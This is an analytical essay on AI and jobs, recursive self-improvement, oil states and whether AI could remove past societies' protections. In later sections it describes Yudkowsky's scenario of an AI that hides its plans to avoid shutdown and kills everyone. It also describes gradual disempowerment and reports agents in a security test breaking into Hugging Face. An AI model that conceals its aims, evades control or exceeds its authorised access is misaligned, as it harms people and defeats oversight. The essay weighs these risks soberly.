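The evidence on jobs is mixed. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their study of American employment and found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This resembles the decline of Victorian bootmakers, whose old trade shrank mainly because young men stopped joining it. Employers may also have hired fewer young people for other reasons, however, such as higher interest rates or a fall in demand for programmers after the pandemic.

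Other findings suggest that AI has had little effect so far. Kapoor and Narayanan summarise the journalist Derek Thompson's view that American unemployment was below 5 per cent, economic growth was average, and even some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI were growing and paying more. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

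On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If both forecasts are right, firms will need slightly fewer workers. The productivity gain works out at less than half a per cent a year, compared with 30 per cent in Davidson's scenario. These findings are compatible with the 19 per cent gap, because a fall in hiring of young people in a few occupations can be too small to show up in national totals.

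### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI companies are the firms most likely to adopt AI quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to having entire files written by agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two the leading American AI companies will each have an effective workforce of hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. If those systems made AI better at research, progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers.

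Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback would have to be. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their model, progress accelerates on its own if

return to research × research gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

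The first term is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set it at 1. They estimate the last term at about 6.5, so halving the computing power an algorithm needs adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

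To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Models have since gained about 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. The feedback therefore seems too weak to sustain itself, especially since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

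The result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. They cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year, not threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual gain. But if research effort has been growing faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher.

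The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may help researchers more than that. In an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026), the company's median researcher spent almost nothing a day on coding agents in February 2026, about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last increase came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart measures how much researchers used AI, so it can't show whether they discovered more with it.

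One reason to expect the feedback to fade is that AI may be making only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick the low-hanging apples. METR tested a similar idea using a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to speed it up further, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The test was hard because people had already found most of the easy improvements, but human researchers trying to go further face the same difficulty.

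AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, training still needs 50.5 per cent of the original computing power, so progress soon stalls unless AI can improve the other process too. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so if a company had a million AI researchers, most of them might have to wait for computing power. Getting more computers depends partly on politics, and local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

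Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely at first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. AI could then get much better at improving AI without making hospitals or construction firms much more productive. In that case, AI research would change quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right about most of the economy.

Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that they don't think the evidence for any of these obstacles is overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Their conclusion is reasonable, because the calculation puts the feedback within a factor of two of the threshold, and several of its inputs are uncertain by at least that much.

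### What would count against slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory allows for rapid technical progress, so a much better AI model would not refute it. They say so, and were puzzled when disappointment with GPT-5 moved people towards their view. Testing the theory requires looking at what firms and workers do. The thresholds in the table are rough because the two sides haven't agreed on any.

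| Measure | Recent reading | What would count against slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| AI's time horizon on software tasks | From about 3.5 hours to at least 16 in under a year | Nothing, because the theory allows for rapid progress |
| American firms using AI | From 18% to 22% in eight months | A rise of 20 points or more in a year, with AI doing much of the firms' work |
| Productivity | Nine in ten executives report no effect | Growth above 5% a year in rich countries for several years |
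| Jobs | A gap among young workers, but no widespread losses | Many occupations shrinking by much more than 2.5% a year |
| Reorganisation | Usually takes years | Hospitals, banks and factories redesigning their work around AI within months |

The jobs threshold is roughly the rate at which an occupation can shrink through retirement alone, if careers last 40 years. A faster decline forces people out mid-career, as happened to the handloom weavers. A recession can also do this for a year or two, so to meet the threshold, the losses would have to continue while output was growing.

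No single row would settle the question, because firms could all buy AI subscriptions and hardly use them, and productivity can jump when an economy recovers from a recession. Rapid changes in firms, productivity and jobs together would be much harder to attribute to causes other than AI, particularly outside the software industry.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes a similar test for institutions. If labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, AI is following the usual pattern, but if it overwhelms them within months, it probably isn't. Official productivity figures come out months late, and statisticians often revise them, so a change that fast might show up first in the AI companies' own records. Cunningham and colleagues want the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they split research spending between people and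 computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

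## Whether the protections of past societies would survive transformative AI

Even if AI spreads slowly, it could leave people worse off than earlier upheavals did. In most of the historical cases, rulers and employers needed people's work, disasters stayed within one region, governments had some time to respond, and people who were losing out could fight back. Writers on AI have argued that it could take away each of these protections. Some of their arguments are based on what has already happened, and others on AI systems that nobody has built.

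### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. They would slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaced human participation. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people in order to run, so they have to keep enough of them healthy, trained and willing to cooperate, whatever their leaders would prefer. If AI ended that dependence, people might find institutions much harder to steer.

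In the economy, the pressure comes from competition. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so an owner who would rather employ people has to follow or lose customers. Firms also hand decisions to AI, because a manager who checks everything slows the work down. People then lose influence as customers as well as workers. Once wages stop, a family that lived on them and owns no shares has almost no influence over what firms produce, however fast the economy is growing.

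Culture has also depended on people, who made and passed on every story, custom and belief. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write stories and act as companions, so ideas could spread because they hold attention or suit the companies that run the systems, even if they harm the people who take them up. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes otherwise fairly sceptical of the paper, calls this a great point. Cultures once had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that limit would no longer apply.

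Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a year of school costs a government 10,000 dollars per pupil and raises the taxes that the pupil later pays by 15,000. The government will pay for the school even if it cares only about money. If AI takes most of the jobs and the extra tax falls to 2,000, the government will close the school unless voters or its own principles stop it.

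Soldiers can also refuse to attack a crowd, as some did in Moscow in 1991. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with automated security forces would no longer have to worry about such refusals. Such a government might also let AI draft and apply its laws until few people understood them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce one another. AI companies could spend their profits on persuading people to hand over more decisions, and the people they persuaded would elect governments that set fewer limits on the companies. But the same connections could protect people. Voters who still have power can tax the companies, and people with a secure income can pay for independent newspapers and political parties. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the harmful loop would prevail because a country or firm that holds back may lose ground to one that doesn't. This is plausible for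 armies and exporters, but less so for courts and primary schools, which hardly compete with foreign ones.

People could also own the AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that they could have AI invest for them, much as they use fund managers now, so they could lose their wages and still have an income. It finds the danger of disempowerment convincing mainly if AI systems pursue goals of their own or if a few people gather most of the power. Such a concentration of power seems plausible, because most people own little besides a home and a pension. Living entirely on shares is also risky, because shareholders depend on the state to keep enforcing their claims and would have no wages to fall back on if it stopped.

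British history partly supports both sides. Tax officials still collect revenue in the King's name, although he has no say in how the government spends it, so formal ownership can long outlast control. But kings lost that control in open conflict, rather than gradually and without noticing. Their opponents executed Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688, and later kings knew what might happen if they resisted. The royal family is still rich, which suggests that people can lose power and stay comfortable, but only as long as whoever holds power allows it.

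### The test of the oil states

Some governments already get much of their money from oil or mineral rents rather than from their people's work. Researchers call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a partial precedent for governments that get their money from AI.

*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI tokens (the small units of text that models process), makes the comparison more bluntly. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their rulers have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Oman, which has one of the best records of any oil state.

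*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, each received slightly more than 8,000 dollars a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, a drop of 94 per cent. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money, they fell from 263 to 109, a drop of 59 per cent, and stayed above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

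Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that the rulers faced. In the 1960s and 1970s Oman's sultans were fighting Marxist rebels who wanted to overthrow them, and clinics and schools were a way to win people away from the rebels. Oil made this affordable, since a government with oil can often pay for both soldiers and schools, whereas a poor one has to choose. Separatists don't give rulers the same reason to provide services, because better schools won't satisfy people who want their own country, and the government can fight them in one region.

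They also tested the idea on countries around the world. In the 15 years after such a movement appeared in an oil-rich country, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich countries without one. Inequality in health and education fell too, though the results for primary schools were mixed. Rebellions don't happen at random, so something else may explain part of the gap. Still, the result counts against the simple claim that rulers neglect anyone whose work they don't need.

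Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers provided welfare because they feared their subjects, even though they didn't need tax revenue from them. Surveillance by AI could find an organised movement before it grew, and automated forces could suppress it without the risk that soldiers would change sides. A ruler with both would no longer have that reason to provide welfare. But Eibl and Hertog also argue that welfare programmes are hard to withdraw once people rely on them, so it would matter whether the programmes existed before the ruler had these technologies.

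Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well. It had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it found oil in 1969, and its national oil fund now holds over 300,000 dollars for each Norwegian. But only about 30 per cent of government revenue comes from oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. So while Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall, we can't infer from it that a democracy would survive if the state no longer needed its people's work and taxes.

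Qatar is closer to that situation. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do nearly all the work in private firms, while citizens receive free health care, schooling and well-paid government jobs. The state needs the foreigners' labour more than the citizens', yet it treats the citizens far better. This is hard to explain if people are treated well because they are needed. But Qatar has few citizens, so supporting them is cheap. A large country could do the same only if AI made it enormously richer and its government chose to share the wealth.

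Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large literature that links oil with autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth, but scholars still dispute its methods. Eibl and Hertog point to one common mistake. Suppose oil raises a country's income from 2,000 to 20,000 dollars a person. If researchers compare its schools with those of other countries at 20,000 dollars, they will probably conclude that oil harms education, even if the schools are much better than they were before the oil.

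In some statistical analyses, oil hindered democracy only from about 1980, after governments in developing countries had taken over oil income that foreign companies used to keep. The political effect of wealth from AI may therefore depend on whether governments, companies or the public receive it.

Princeton University describes a model in which dependence on mining or drilling corrupts public institutions. Less of the money then reaches schools and roads, other industries fail to develop, and the country becomes even more dependent. The researchers say this is why countries like Congo are more common than countries like Norway. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that compares AI with oil, objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions caused their different outcomes. The objection is fair, so Oman and Equatorial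 Guinea are a more useful comparison, though they also differ in many ways.

*Position* is right that its tax would have to become law while governments still depended on their voters, because a government that no longer depended on them would have little reason to pass it.

### When every region fails together

Luke Kemp thinks many past collapses freed ordinary people, but he doesn't expect the next one to. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) treats today's world as one interconnected system, the "Global Goliath". Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame* that Kemp compares this system to a ladder without rungs, because the higher people climb, the further they have to fall.

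One of Kemp's reasons is weapons. When the western Roman state broke up, its rivals fought with swords and spears, whereas thermonuclear warheads could kill people in countries that had no part in the conflict. Another is climate change, which he says is warming the planet about ten times as fast as it warmed before the worst mass extinction, 252 million years ago. He also argues that people could once leave a failing state and farm. Far fewer could do so now, since most people in rich countries have never grown a crop and many farmers depend on factory-made fertiliser and fuel from abroad.

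Foreign help would also be scarcer, because the countries that usually send it could be in the same trouble. The Bronze Age kingdoms had this problem too, but their collapse did not reach China or the Americas.

AI could make essential institutions more likely to fail at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if these institutions share the same models and infrastructure, their failures may no longer be independent. Suppose ten countries run their payment systems on separate software, and each system has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If all ten countries use one AI model, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that a flaw in it stops every system that year, the chance rises to 1 in 100.

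Something like this has already happened with ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide in a day, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most were working again within about a week, because the fault was simple and engineers everywhere had access to instructions for fixing it.

That quick repair supports the case for optimism. Richer societies have more to spare in an emergency, and they know far more. Deaths from natural disasters have fallen greatly since the 1920s, although the world's population has roughly quadrupled. Scientists had several vaccines against Covid within a year of identifying the virus. Knowledge is also harder to lose than it was. Greece lost writing because only a few palace scribes used it, whereas today millions of people can read a chemistry textbook and libraries on every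 continent hold copies. Kemp himself counts vaccines, low infant mortality and widespread literacy as achievements, though he credits unions and other campaigns with spreading most of the benefits.

These gains mostly show that rich societies cope well with disasters that leave the rest of the world working. Vaccine makers in 2020 could still buy glass, chemicals and freezers. If a war or an AI failure stopped those industries everywhere, the knowledge would survive, but people might be unable to use it for years. Kemp's case is therefore strong for nuclear war but weaker for most other shocks, including an AI failure that engineers could repair in a week. He gives no good reason to think that wealth has made moderate disasters more dangerous.

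AI could help with recovery too. A town that lost its engineers could ask an AI system how to repair a pump, provided the system ran on a local computer with its own power. If it ran only in a distant data centre, the town would lose access when the collapse cut off the data centre's power or the network connection.

### How much time there would be

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI since the 2000s, expects that people would have almost no time to respond. In a scenario he has often used, an AI far more intelligent than people sends protein designs to a laboratory that makes them to order. It persuades or pays someone to mix the proteins, and the mixture builds microscopic machines that spread unseen and kill everyone at once. Unlike the AI in Kokotajlo's comparison with Cortés, this one needs no human allies. It also gives no warning, because an AI clever enough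 to win would not risk being switched off by attacking early.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that catastrophe could instead build up from smaller harms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her scenario, in which several problems grow at the same time. AI assistants manipulate people, hackers and makers of biological weapons become more capable, surveillance destroys trust, and economies become unstable as governments violate more rights. None of these problems would be fatal alone, but together they would wear down a society's ability to recover until one more crisis made it collapse.

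This resembles what *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls gradual or accumulative loss of control. In the version it describes, AI takes over so many jobs that people can't afford to live. No single system or decision causes the harm, so according to the paper, much of the work of preventing it will probably fall to those who manage AI's place in society and make sure people's needs are met.

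Small losses can add up. Suppose an electricity grid has 20 per cent spare capacity and loses 3 percentage points of that every year to neglect and cyberattacks. For the first three years, a cold week that raises demand by 10 per cent does no harm. After the fourth year the grid has only 8 per cent to spare, and the same weather causes blackouts, which people would probably blame on the weather rather than the earlier losses.

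The two scenarios call for different defences. Kasirzadeh's leaves years to repair the grid or pass a law, but people may not agree that anything is wrong. In Yudkowsky's, everyone would agree only when it was too late to act. If a hostile program doubled the number of computers it controls every six hours, it would go from one to about a thousand in two and a half days, and to about a million in five. A security team that needed a week to find it would be too late to stop it.

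In August 2026, METR reported on an incident from the previous month in which agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible. That would be fast enough in Kasirzadeh's scenario but far too slow in Yudkowsky's, although people did find and contain these agents.

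Yudkowsky's scenario also makes two large assumptions that no incident can yet confirm. The AI would have to design machines that work almost the first time, without the years of failed experiments that such inventions usually need. It would also have to do this before a weaker system tried something similar, failed and frightened governments into acting. Neither is impossible, but very high intelligence doesn't guarantee either, so each needs its own argument.

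Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem of timing as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is people's ability to understand, monitor and stop them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap widens. Nobody can measure either quantity on an agreed scale. A widening gap needn't mean disaster if the safeguards still have some margin, and a constant gap might already be unsafe. So the formula doesn't predict anything, but it helps show why fast AI progress alone is weak evidence of catastrophe. Monitoring could also improve quickly, especially if AI does some of it.

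### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, complains that people in the gradual scenarios hardly react to what is happening to them. He finds that every feedback loop in Kasirzadeh's scenario and in that of Kulveit and colleagues makes matters worse. Historically, disruptive technologies have also provoked opposition, including from the Luddites and from the farm labourers who broke threshing machines. The conflict can also come much later. He thinks it plausible that printing with movable type, which began in Europe in the fifteenth century, contributed to the religious wars of the following two centuries.

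He expects AI to divide societies. People whose jobs or friendships depend on AI could become "AI-loyalists", and those who lose work or freedom could form a movement against it. In early forms of this opposition, some protesters have gone on hunger strike, others have tried to corrupt the data that companies use to train models, and unions have bargained over AI. Many of the workers at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

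Countries would probably also develop differently. Jedlička points out that the European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and that China's government keeps tighter control over the technology and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues describe global and permanent disempowerment, which would require all of these governments to fail. They could answer that competition pushes every country in the same direction, but forty years of competition didn't make the Soviet Union and the United States alike.

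Jedlička goes too far when he treats the scenarios as ignoring revolt. As he acknowledges, Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution and argue that AI security forces would prevent it. The disagreement is about whether resistance would work, and the historical evidence supports him less than he suggests. The Luddites fought back, but power looms spread anyway, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

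Resistance has worked best when the other side needed the people resisting. Hollywood's writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios had no good substitute for them. If they had struck after AI could write a successful film, the studios might have let them leave. So people have a much better chance if they start opposing AI before it can replace them, rather than waiting until it has done harm.

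This makes Jedlička's most original idea more important than he seems to realise. He argues that the expectation of powerful AI could disrupt society before the AI exists, and calls such a break a "social singularity". The technological singularity is the supposed point at which AI improves beyond human control. In a similar way, a sound bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A belief can also prevent what it predicts, for example if people who fear an AI takeover persuade governments to stop the research.

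A social singularity happens only when the reaction becomes strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or slow regulators alone don't count. But Jedlička doesn't say how much change would count, which makes the idea hard to test. It fits the outcome whether or not governments restrict AI, because a lack of restrictions would just mean the reaction was too weak. Kuran's theory of hidden discontent, which Jedlička cites to explain why nobody could foresee the timing, is similarly hard to test.

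He acknowledges other limits. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. The evidence from societies that survived earlier technologies may also mislead us, because we know less about those that didn't. And people might live through something like gradual disempowerment for a long time before unrest broke out, apparently without warning. That slow build-up and sudden break, as in the Soviet Union, seems at least as likely as a smooth slide into powerlessness.

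### Evidence and assumptions

The table separates what people can observe now from what each argument has to assume about future AI.

| Protection that AI might remove | What people can observe now | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers need people | Some oil states neglect their people and others don't | AI can replace most workers, officials and soldiers |
| Disasters stay regional | Nuclear weapons, world trade and software that fails worldwide | Essential services everywhere come to rely on a few AI systems |
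| Governments have time to respond | OpenAI took about a week to trace an attack by its own agents | An AI can hide its plans, then win within days |
| People can fight back | Luddites lost, and Hollywood's writers won | Surveillance and automated forces work well enough to stop any movement |

The evidence is strongest for the worldwide spread of disasters, although much of it has nothing to do with AI. Nuclear war, for example, would be a global disaster even if AI stopped improving. Researchers have tested the mechanism behind the claim about rulers but not its starting point, because most governments still depend heavily on workers. In 2022, taxes on company profits provided less than an eighth of government revenue on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards a half while income taxes shrank, these governments would resemble oil states much more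 closely.

The claim about a sudden AI takeover depends most on assumptions. Current systems can break into computers, but Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the steps after it. Anyone who argues that humans would go extinct would have to explain why people failed to intervene and why no scattered group survived or adapted.

The four assumptions in the table are related, however. An AI that could replace most soldiers and officials could probably also run a surveillance system, and governments that trusted it with those jobs would probably rely on it for essential services. If each assumption had a 50 per cent chance of coming true and they were independent, all four would come true only about 6 per cent of the time. Because they are related, the chance of losing several protections together could be much higher than that,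 and closer to the chance of building such an AI in the first place.
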